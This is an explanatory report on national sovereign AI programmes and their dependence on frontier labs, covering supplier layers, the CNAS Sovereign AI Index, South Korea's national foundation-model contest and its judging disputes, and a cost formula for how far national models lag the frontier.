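# National sovereign AI programmes and dependence on frontier labs

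## What do national AI programmes build, and what counts as dependence?

A sovereign AI programme is a government-backed effort to gain national control over AI models, the chips and data centres that run them, or the data used to train them. Most such programmes date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The most capable models come from a small group of companies called frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and about 90 per cent of the computing power for models of that class is in the United States and China. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists four reasons why governments elsewhere want their own AI: keeping critical systems secure and running, capturing economic value, getting models that fit local language and law, and gaining a say in international rules.

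All of these reflect a wish to rely less on foreign suppliers. It is hard to check whether a programme has that effect, because it can replace one foreign supplier with another, and because the country's reliance would also have changed without a programme.

### The layers of an AI system

An AI service needs six kinds of input. Chips do the calculations, and data centres house, power and cool them. Cloud software turns this hardware into computing and storage that customers can rent. The other three inputs are the model, the data used to train it, and the application that a civil servant or pupil uses.

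Other lists divide AI into different layers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from the common "five-layer cake", with energy at the bottom. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, counts eight layers, including education and cybersecurity. The choice of list matters little as long as it has separate entries for suppliers that a country could lose independently of one another.

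Countries usually own some layers and rent or import the rest. India has domestic language models, for example, but CSET notes that it relies on American firms for much of its cloud computing and for advanced chips. Even the owners of a bottleneck depend on others. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that Taiwan's leading chip factories need foreign equipment and software, and that ASML, the Dutch company that makes some of that equipment, needs specialised optical and laser suppliers. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control every layer. That seems right, so the useful questions are about particular layers.

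### How developers make a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the weights start at random values, the model predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science.

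A pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. To turn it into a useful one, developers post-train it, first on examples of good answers and then by rewarding some of its outputs and penalising others. Post-training needs less computing than pretraining but much more human labour, and it determines much of how the finished assistant behaves.

Two other techniques matter a great deal to countries with modest budgets. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, such as court judgments in the national language, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, which gives the student part of the teacher's ability without the teacher's costs. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at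 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running the finished model, which is called inference, also takes chips every time someone asks a question. Who can run the model depends on how the developer releases it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet. Anyone can download the published weights of an open-weight model and run them under the terms of the licence.

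### Four kinds of programme

Switzerland's Apertus is a clear example of a national model trained from scratch. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in more than 1,000 languages, entirely on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer. The next version also drew on foreign models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team generated worked solutions in mathematics and instruction-following with Google's Gemma and three Chinese models, Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax, and used an open-weight OpenAI model to rewrite answers to dangerous prompts. Training on other models' output in this way is called distillation. Because these teacher models were open-weight, no supplier could have switched them off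 halfway through. But a much better Apertus may need better teacher models, and the Swiss do not control whether anyone releases them.

**A fine-tuned foreign model.** Taiwan's TAIDE developers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3, open-weight models from the American company Meta, on local government and business data in traditional Chinese and English. Lawfare puts the cost at $7.4 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs.

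In a **domestic compute** programme, the government pays for chips and data centres at home and may leave the choice of model to others. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips inside the emirate. Oracle, an American cloud company, operates it.

**Localised access to a closed model.** OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula and teaching methods. Estonia does not receive the weights. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localisation may affect language or tone but does not override the binding rules that OpenAI applies to its models everywhere. The pilot is part of the OpenAI for Countries scheme. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found that the scheme had 18 initiatives under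 way in June 2026. They describe the offer as access rather than ownership, since customers can neither inspect nor modify the underlying system.

Many countries combine these approaches. A ministry might fine-tune a foreign model on domestic machines and subscribe to a closed model for harder work.

### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The fullest public list of such programmes comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (August 2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, and four in five of those are for infrastructure, meaning data centres, supercomputers or schemes that give researchers and companies computing time. Across the whole list, 59 per cent of projects are for infrastructure, 32 per cent for models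 and 9 per cent for data, according to CNAS's page for the list, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

According to CNAS, about 40 per cent of the model projects are built from scratch, a new high. Its index page, however, lists 21 from-scratch projects out of roughly 63, or a third, and CNAS does not explain the difference. Of the foreign models that the other projects disclose as their base, three-fifths are American, and Llama is the most common. But only 25 projects disclose a base at all, so the base of many others is not publicly known. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an analysis of the index's first version, counts 40 projects that disclosed how they were building, of which 17 worked from scratch, 19 used an open-weight base and 4 did both.

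To be included in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a project needs a documented government instrument, such as a contract or a law, and a material contribution. If its budget is public, it must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models or data. Computing projects must be in the country or its region. CNAS excludes the United States and China, private ventures without state backing, and anything announced or active only before December 2022. It includes projects that governments have only announced, and warns that some may never materialise.

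The CNAS index omits contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf commercial AI, even if the supplier fine-tunes the product for the customer, unless the purchase adds materially to domestic capability. For example, a school system's adoption of a localised ChatGPT would probably not appear. The index therefore shows fairly well what governments build, but it is a poor measure of how far they rely on frontier labs, because much of that reliance comes from ordinary purchases.

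It also counts each project as one entry, whatever its size. A computing grant of about $4.2 million at the University of Cape Town counts the same as the Abu Dhabi cloud, which involves more than 800 times as much money. The United Arab Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, but CNAS cautions that these totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

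### Three tests of dependence

Dependence here means exposure to loss. Buying something abroad does not by itself make a country dependent in this sense. Three questions settle how exposed it is:

1. Can the supplier withdraw the thing, or change it, against the country's wishes?
2. How much would the country lose?
3. How long would a replacement take?

British financial regulators already ask banks something close to this. Firms must identify their important services, set the longest disruption each can tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit under severe but plausible conditions. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, wants firms to extend this discipline to AI, and notes that a supplier may alter the model behind a service without the service going down, which is why the first test includes the word "change". Answers then keep arriving on time and in the right format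 while their quality falls, and monitoring that looks only for outages misses the decline.

A different approach gives each country a score. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, rate data (D), compute (C), control of models (M) and fit with local norms (N) between 0 and 1, and add them up with policy weights:

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N, where the weights sum to 1.

This is useful for dividing a budget, which is its purpose in the paper, but it is a flawed measure of exposure because strength in one layer makes up for weakness in another. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 on data, compute and norms and 0.1 on models gets 0.7 overall. If its hospitals all run on one closed foreign model, they still stop on the day that model becomes unavailable. The three tests avoid the averaging but don't produce a single number. They also have to start from a particular service, since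 the same supplier can be vital to a tax office and unimportant to a museum.

### Which supplier?

The term "foreign dependence" covers companies that can do very different kinds of harm. The times in this table are rough judgements based on how each input works, not measurements.

| Supplier | What it can cut off | What stops at once | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab with a closed model | Access, or the version that users have tested | Every application that calls the model | Days with a tested substitute, months without |
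| Cloud firm | Rented machines and the software around them | Everything that runs there, whoever made the model | Months |
| Chipmaker | New chips, spare parts, software updates | Usually nothing, since installed chips go on working | Years, if no equal supplier exists |
| Open-weight developer | Future releases, and the licence terms on them | Nothing, since downloaded weights go on working | Weeks to months, to fine-tune a rival's model |

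The risk in the first row is the most sudden. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, stress that a state that produces frontier models can end access to them within days and without notice, as users of Anthropic's two most advanced models found in June 2026. Cloud firms add a legal risk, because a company's home government can make demands of it wherever its data centres are. A data centre on national soil may therefore still be subject to foreign law through its operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) develops this point from a review of 775 data centres outside the United States.

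When exposure to each supplier is measured separately, a programme can reduce, shift or entrench dependence. It reduces dependence if the country would lose less from a disruption to the services that matter, or recover faster, than it would have without the programme. It shifts dependence if exposure to one foreign supplier falls while exposure to another rises by a similar amount. It entrenches dependence if total exposure, or the cost of switching supplier, ends up higher.

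CNAS describes national data centres as a shift "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". That is accurate, but the shift can still be worthwhile. A ministry that swaps a closed model for imported chips stops relying on a supplier that can halt its work within a week. Its new supplier can disrupt its plans over several years, which leaves time to react. Meinhardt and colleagues see entrenchment as a real possibility when a single American company provides several layers together and leaving one means leaving them all.

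### Compared with what?

All of these definitions compare a programme's results with what would have happened without it. Comparing a country before and after a programme gives wrong answers because AI use is rising almost everywhere. Even if the programme is working well, the country's reliance on foreign models may grow because its offices use AI for more things. Full independence is also a poor benchmark, since every programme falls short of it.

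Without a national programme, a country would usually either buy foreign services or have its agencies download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Meta and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, publish weights whether or not a given government has a strategy, so agencies would be free to run a model themselves anyway. A programme should be credited only with what it adds, such as better performance in a small language, machines that agencies could not have afforded on their own, or staff who know how to replace the model.

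The comparison should also include costs. Tanner and colleagues warn of stranded or underused investment. Money spent on an idle data centre could have paid for contracts with a second supplier and a tested fallback. A successful programme can even increase exposure. If a localised foreign assistant becomes popular in every school, losing it would do more harm than if the schools had never adopted it.

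### One ministry

Suppose a justice ministry in a country with a small language uses an American lab's closed model, over the internet, to translate and summarise case files. The lab can withdraw the model or replace the version the ministry tested. If access ends, the service stops and the backlog goes to human translators. A replacement requires a new contract, a security review and fresh testing on legal text, which together take perhaps six months.

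The national programme then gives the ministry an open-weight foreign model, fine-tuned on the country's own judgments and running on machines in the ministry's building. Nobody abroad can switch it off or quietly alter it. If the foreign developer stops publishing, the ministry loses future improvements but keeps today's service. If the ministry has also kept its training data and test cases, engineers could fine-tune a different base model in perhaps a few weeks. The ministry still depends on a supply of chips to replace failed ones and to expand, but that pressure builds up over years. It also gets worse results on any task where the closed model was better, even if a cut-off never comes.

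If the ministry would otherwise have stayed with the closed service, the programme has greatly reduced its dependence on the frontier lab but added a slower-acting dependence on a chipmaker. If the ministry's own engineers were about to download the same model anyway, most of that gain would have come without the programme, which contributed only the fine-tuning and perhaps the machines. In either case, the gain is smaller if staff still use the closed service for difficult files, or if the ministry lays off its translators because the new tool works so well.

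In a real case close to this one, the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the result does this better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. Llama Scout is a suitable comparison because the canton could have downloaded it without any Swiss programme. However, the comparison covers only one such model and one task, and the canton could also have fine-tuned a foreign model on the same documents.

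## What has South Korea's contest for a national model shown?

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project. It wanted a model that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without a foreign lab, with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. It set up a contest between several teams instead of backing a single developer. The state supplies the teams with chips, data and money for researchers. About every six months it judges their results, drops the weakest team and gives that team's resources to the others.

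Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five, led by Naver Cloud (part of the company behind Korea's main search portal), LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, NC AI, and a start-up called Upstage. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the support they received. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams to use. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news and video that all the teams shared, and each team also got about $2 million to buy its own data. The government offered each team about $1.4 million more to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

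The government's total budget for the contest is about $350 million, roughly what one leading system costs to develop. Korea was spreading that money over several teams and more than two years.

Each team can earn up to 100 points per round: 40 from benchmarks (standard tests with known answers), 35 from a panel of outside experts, and 25 from people who try the models. The original plan was to go from five teams to four, then three, and to have two winners by the end of 2026.

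### The from-scratch rule and Naver's encoders

The ministry's call for proposals required each team to do everything from model design to pretraining, and ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models, according to Digital Today. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that teams could use open-source tools, but had to train the model end to end with their own architecture, data and methods, and that no outside licence could limit their control of the result.

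On 15 January 2026 the ministry announced the results of the first round. LG led with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. As planned, the ministry eliminated the last-placed team, NC AI. It then also disqualified Naver Cloud, which had passed the benchmark stage, because its model used image and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen, including their trained weights. An encoder turns a picture or a sound into numbers that the language model can process.

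Kan and colleagues report three points in Naver's defence. First, the encoders are separate networks that only feed the main language model. Second, the rules on open-source parts had been unclear, and the government settled them only after the teams had submitted their models. It then allowed foreign architectures but required teams to train even auxiliary parts from fresh weights. Third, Naver said it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. The ministry agreed that the Qwen encoders had no licensing restrictions, but held that Naver should have reset the weights and rebuilt them with its own data. Naver accepted the decision and did not try to re-enter.

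Korean academics disagreed about the rule. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University told Digital Today that a model meant for critical national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University replied, in effect, that Koreans need not have trained every part of a model if they have the right to modify and operate it freely.

The three tests of dependence suggest that the second view is right about these particular encoders. Naver already holds the weights under an unrestricted licence, so nothing would stop working if Alibaba turned hostile. How long a replacement would take depends on whether Naver's own encoders were really ready, which the ministry could have found out by asking Naver to make the swap. The state's own support came largely as Nvidia chips, which are much harder to replace and which the rule doesn't cover.

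The case for the rule is stronger if the aim is to build skill. Models go out of date within months, so a contest like this mainly leaves behind a group of people who know how to build the next one. A team that has trained every part from random values has shown that it could do so again if foreign developers stopped publishing, while a team that borrowed encoders has shown this only for the rest of its model. But training from random values is an imperfect sign of independence, because a team can still use distillation from foreign models, as the Swiss partly did for Apertus 1.5. It is unclear how the Korean judges would treat that.

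### The August round

With two teams gone instead of one, the ministry held an extra competition for the empty place. Naver, NC AI and the internet company Kakao did not enter. The winner was Motif Technologies, a start-up of fewer than 30 people that had split off from the AI software company Moreh in February 2025. All four teams published their new models in July 2026, and on 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif.

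This surprised many people because Motif 3 had the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several benchmarks into one number. The index scores below come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), and the contest totals come from *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026), a column on the dispute.

| Team and model | Index score | Share of the best frontier score listed (63) | Contest total | Result |
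|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35 | 56% | 70.6 | Advanced |
| Upstage, Solar Open2 | 37 | 59% | 69.9 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 49% | 69.0 | Advanced |
| Motif Technologies, Motif 3 | 47 | 75% | 65.8 | Eliminated |

No team came near the 95 per cent goal. For comparison, Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) lists index scores of 63 for Claude Opus, 62 for Fable 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6, and gives the official threshold as "above 57". The ministry did not name the frontier score behind that number. Since 95 per cent of 61 is 57.95 and 95 per cent of 63 is 59.85, it probably used GPT-5.6, the lowest of the three. Against Claude Opus the bar would have been almost 60. Motif fell at least ten points short on either reading, and the three teams that advanced fell short by 20 or more. (Index points are not a natural unit, so 75 per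 cent of the score does not mean three-quarters of the usefulness.)

Motif 3 compares better with the open models Korea could otherwise have downloaded. Kan and colleagues put it comfortably ahead of the two best American open-weight models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines' Inkling, and call it the best open model from outside China. It gives a defence ministry that refuses to run Chinese models a better fallback than it had before, but an agency willing to run them gains little.

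### What Motif 3 cost

Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3 cost about $15 million at current prices, including experiments. They conclude that training a strong open model from scratch is within the budget of every major state. Motif had raised only $17 million and had access to 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

Korean government prices provide a rough check on the $15 million estimate. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* reports that each surviving team will get 1,000 B200s for the next stage, at a rental cost of about 40 billion won ($30 million). At that rate, 768 chips would cost about $23 million. If the rental period is about as long as Motif's work took, the estimate may be somewhat low but is the right order of magnitude.

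The estimate covers only computing, not salaries or data, and doesn't account for what the team already knew. Motif had released its first pretrained model, a much smaller one, in June 2025, and had grown out of a company that makes software for AI hardware. Running the model for the public and training its successors would cost more.

Some of the missing cost went abroad. AfterQuery, an American data company, announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3 (서, 2026, *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*, iNews24). AfterQuery tests models on benchmarks, finds their weak spots, and sells data and training methods to fix them. Two of the tests on which it advertised Motif's results are part of the Artificial Analysis index, and critics in the industry suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the index. Motif's chief executive answered that AfterQuery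 sells many kinds of practice tasks for AI agents, that a generally useful model needs such data, and that the scores rose because the model got better at the work. Both explanations could be partly true. People in the industry have asked Motif for results with and without the AfterQuery data, which would help settle the question.

The $15 million figure also reflects a selection effect, because it is the cost of the best of four models, chosen after the scores were known. The LG and SK Telecom teams had far larger companies behind them and built models more than twice the size, but they scored 31 and 35. A government that funded only one team at the start could easily have got one of those models instead, so the realistic price of a Motif 3 includes some of the money spent on the weaker teams.

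### The dispute over the judging

Motif lost even though benchmarks carried the most points. According to the ministry's detailed results, published in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026), only 25 of the 40 benchmark points came from the Artificial Analysis index, and the other 15 came from a Korean public agency's own tests. The ministry divided index scores by four to get contest points, so Motif's 47.4 became 11.9, and its ten-point lead over Upstage on the index was worth 2.5 points. By comparison, the gap between first and last place in the user evaluation was 5 points.

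The scoring gave surprisingly little credit for closing the gap with the frontier. If Motif 3 had reached 57.95 on the index, which is 95 per cent of GPT-5.6's score, and everything else had stayed the same, its total would have risen by about 2.6 points to 68.4, still behind LG's 69.0. A team could therefore have met the project's headline goal and still been eliminated. In practice, a model that much better would probably have pleased the users more as well.

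Kan and colleagues call Motif's last place "baffling". They object that outsiders don't know what tasks the users tried, and that the users knew whose model they were testing, which may have favoured famous names. The ten experts graded teams on criteria such as development strategy, future plans and effects on the wider industry, where a large company has an obvious advantage. Kan and colleagues also heard that some experts feared Motif's foreign investors would take the technology abroad, which is a strange worry because the contest requires teams to publish their models. Kan and colleagues add that Motif may now have to leave Korea to find money and chips.

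The ministry answers that it wants models that people use. *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026) reports that an official told journalists the ministry had for this reason raised the marks experts could award for usefulness from 10 to 15, and that the teams had agreed to the weights before they were published. The user panels were made up of 49 heads of AI start-ups and about 185 members of the public chosen at random within quotas for age and sex. Upstage earned credit for putting its model into the web portal Daum and for running it on Korean-made chips from FuriosaAI. SK Telecom had supplied an earlier model for defence work. The judges liked LG's attention to safety and its work with international organisations. The ministry praised Motif's results on hard coding and agent tests but found its model less usable.

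Rewarding use is reasonable, because a national model reduces dependence only where it replaces a foreign one. Company size also can't fully explain the results, since Upstage is also a start-up and came second. But the judging was weak because it mixed up the quality of a model with the reach of the company behind it. A government can supply reach, for instance by using a model in its own services, much more easily than it can supply a team able to train one. Blind testing would have taken little effort and removed the most obvious complaint.

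Motif at first accepted the result, but nine days later it objected and asked for the detailed scores, the criteria and a fresh review. 김 (2026) reported in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* that the agency that runs the contest dismissed the objection on 10 September.

### Two finalists and a separate frontier project

According to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, the ministry now does not expect to choose the two finalists until February 2027. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage therefore all remain in the contest as of early December.

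By September 2026, Korean media were reporting that the ministry was reviewing the whole project, including whether to hold the last evaluation. The state had by then put in about 200 billion won ($150 million), according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, responded that the contest would go on and that Korea would pursue a frontier model at the same time. The ministry's explanation was that American and Chinese models had advanced too fast. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, criticised this explanation, saying that those models were already advancing when the contest began and that "what was lacking was our strategy", according to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

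The new frontier project is about ten times as large as the contest. It would receive 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment in return for shares, matched by private companies, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Of the public money, 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It contains 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent to start work on a top-tier Korean model, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

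Support will therefore be much more concentrated, though perhaps not on a single company. The ministry intends to choose one lead developer by competitive tender, possibly in February, and to start in March. Single firms, consortia and special-purpose companies can all apply, according to IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first thought of giving the frontier work to the two finalists. It switched to an open call because it feared charges of favouritism, as the new project offers more than 10,000 chips and the contest about 1,000 per company, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The finalists can choose between joining the frontier project and adapting their models to particular industries. The ministry has promised start-ups and companies from outside the contest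 a fair chance, so Motif could presumably bid as well.

The goal has also changed. In an interview in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and said that Korea could aim to come close to China's best open models. But Korean companies can already download these models, and *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"* (서, 2026) reports that Bae admits many Korean workplaces use them. So if the project succeeds, most users will get roughly the capability they could have had anyway.

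They would gain security of supply. Chinese developers may stop publishing their models, and some already attach conditions. Moonshot, for instance, requires any business that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models to negotiate a separate agreement before it offers Kimi K3. A Korean equivalent would protect against this and would suit users who distrust Chinese weights. It is hard to say whether that is worth $3.5 billion of public money, especially as more than four-fifths of it would go on chips from one American supplier, Nvidia. Korea's much larger plan for private data centres also relies on Nvidia.

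Some Korean experts doubt that the country needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the contest's winners with few customers. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say what the frontier project should achieve and by when, because the frontier will have moved by next year. A computer scientist at Keimyung University, more worried about demand, told 김 that the government should build fewer public chatbots itself and become the first customer of Korean AI companies, so that start-ups have a record of sales to show other buyers.

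## How far behind the frontier does a nationally trained model stay?

Motif reached three-quarters of the best frontier score on one index with about $15 million of computing. How far other countries would trail on a similar budget depends largely on how fast the cost of training the world's best model rises each year and how fast the cost of training a model of any fixed ability falls.

### How fast the two costs change

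Frontier training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026. Each year, developers use about five times as much computing for their leading models, but chips also deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar, which offsets part of the increase. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion to train a leading model in late 2027, up from hundreds of millions in 2026.

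The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls partly because chips get cheaper and partly because developers find better algorithms and data, which reduce the computing needed. The size of that reduction is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while the estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026) run from 3-fold to 60-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Labs often don't disclose how much computing they used, and benchmarks soon become too easy to show long-run trends. Some of the statistical models also wrongly assume that all labs are equally efficient at any one time.

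The 60× estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks how the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of ability falls over time. This is closer to what a country needs to know, because a follower can copy published methods and use distillation. One commenter on the post thought 60× was too high but 3× was too low for followers, since estimates based on pretraining leave out distillation and post-training.

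Running a model is a separate cost from training it. Epoch AI's David Roodman and Lynette Bye reported in September 2026 that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, but they measured what users pay for a given result, which is a poor guide to the cost of training. The rate also varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an analysis in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Lower running costs help a ministry whichever model it uses, including a Chinese or American one it has downloaded, so they are not a reason to train a model at home.

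### A formula for the lag

Let C be the cost of training today's frontier model and B the country's budget. Suppose that C grows g-fold a year, and that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls f-fold a year. The frontier model of L years ago then cost C/g^L when it was new. Matching it has since become cheaper by a factor of f^L, so today it costs C/(gf)^L. Setting this equal to B and solving for L gives the age of the frontier model that the budget can match:

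L = ln(C/B) / ln(gf)

If C = $1 billion, B = $15 million, and g = f = 3, the frontier model costs 67 times the budget. The lag is then ln 67 / ln 9, or 4.2 / 2.2, which is about 1.9 years.

Increasing the budget tenfold, to $150 million, would cut that lag by only about one year. If the budget stays at $15 million while frontier costs keep tripling annually, the lag grows by half a year every year (ln(g)/ln(gf) = 0.5). The national model still improves, but more slowly than the frontier. To stay 1.9 years behind, the country would have to triple its budget every year, from $15 million to $405 million in three years.

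L measures how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, which scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The forward-looking gap, the time until the follower reaches today's frontier, is longer. At a constant budget it equals ln(C/B)/ln(f), because the country has to wait for the cost of today's best model to fall from C to B. With the same numbers that takes 3.8 years, so a minister who hears "two years behind" would be wrong to expect today's best model in two years.

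The next table replaces the round numbers with 2026 estimates. It uses g = 3.5 and multiplies each estimate of the fall in computing by 1.49 to allow for cheaper chips.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Yearly fall in cost (f) | Lag of a $15 million model | Lag added each year at a constant budget | Wait for today's frontier level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.5 years | 5.5 months | 2.8 years |
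| 10-fold | 15-fold | 1.1 years | 4 months | 1.6 years |
| 60-fold | 89-fold | 9 months | 2.5 months | 11 months |

Although the estimates of how much computing needs fall differ by a factor of 20, a country with $15 million is nine to 18 months behind the frontier under all of them. It falls further behind each year unless it spends more.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a follower lacks only money. It also compares costs that cover different things. Epoch's cost series counts the chips and energy for the final training run, but AI labs use most of their computing for experiments, as Ho explains in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though much of that presumably went on serving customers. If the full cost of a frontier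 model is ten times the cost of its final run, the lag in the first two rows of the table rises by seven to ten months.

Failed runs matter less than one might expect. If only every second attempt produces a usable model, the budget is in effect half as large, which adds two or three months in the same two rows. (A programme that can afford only one attempt faces a different problem, since it may end up with nothing.)

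Efficiency gains may also be smaller for teams with small budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the basis of today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much computing as the Transformer in a tiny run and 26 times as much in a run 30 times larger. If later improvements also help larger runs more, frontier labs gain more from them than national teams do. But the paper extrapolates over five orders of magnitude from very small experiments, so its findings justify caution about the table but not a correction to it.

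Smooth growth rates also hide jumps. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, widening when a frontier lab finds a new method and closing once the others work out what it did. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and several other labs followed within months. Apertus, the Swiss model, gained an optional reasoning mode with version 1.5 in July 2026, 22 months after OpenAI's release.

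Ho guesses that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, though probably not ten-fold across a broad range of abilities. Smaller models learn less from a teacher. When DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the version with 32 billion weights scored 62 per cent on a test of graduate-level science and the version with 7 billion scored 49 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for R1. Frontier labs can also keep their best models from the public, which would leave followers with weaker teachers.

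### Apertus against the formula

Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at the Ticino company Artificialy, estimates that the first version of the Swiss model Apertus was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025 (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). This is one engineer's judgement, but his company builds products on Apertus and has no obvious reason to understate its quality.

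Training Apertus took three months on more than 4,000 chips, according to swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model*. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, those nearly 9 million chip-hours would have cost about $17 million, close to the estimate for Motif 3. SATW's *Compliant by design* puts the electricity alone at over a million francs. If a frontier model cost about $300 million at the time, the formula gives a lag of nine months to a year for a budget of this size. Apertus was roughly twice that far behind.

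A shortage of computing doesn't explain the difference. By a standard rule of thumb, a training run takes six calculations per weight per token. For the larger of Switzerland's Apertus models, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI estimates 4.0 × 10²⁴, about a third less, for the version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May 2025. Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, scores that model at 142, about the same as OpenAI's o1, which came out five months earlier, so DeepSeek trailed the frontier by about five months.

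DeepSeek's advantage comes partly from its model's design, which saves computing by activating only a small share of the weights for each token, whereas Apertus uses all of them. DeepSeek had also trained several earlier generations of models and already worked out how to teach a model to reason. Such know-how accounts for more than a year of the gap here, and a government can't buy it the way it buys chips.

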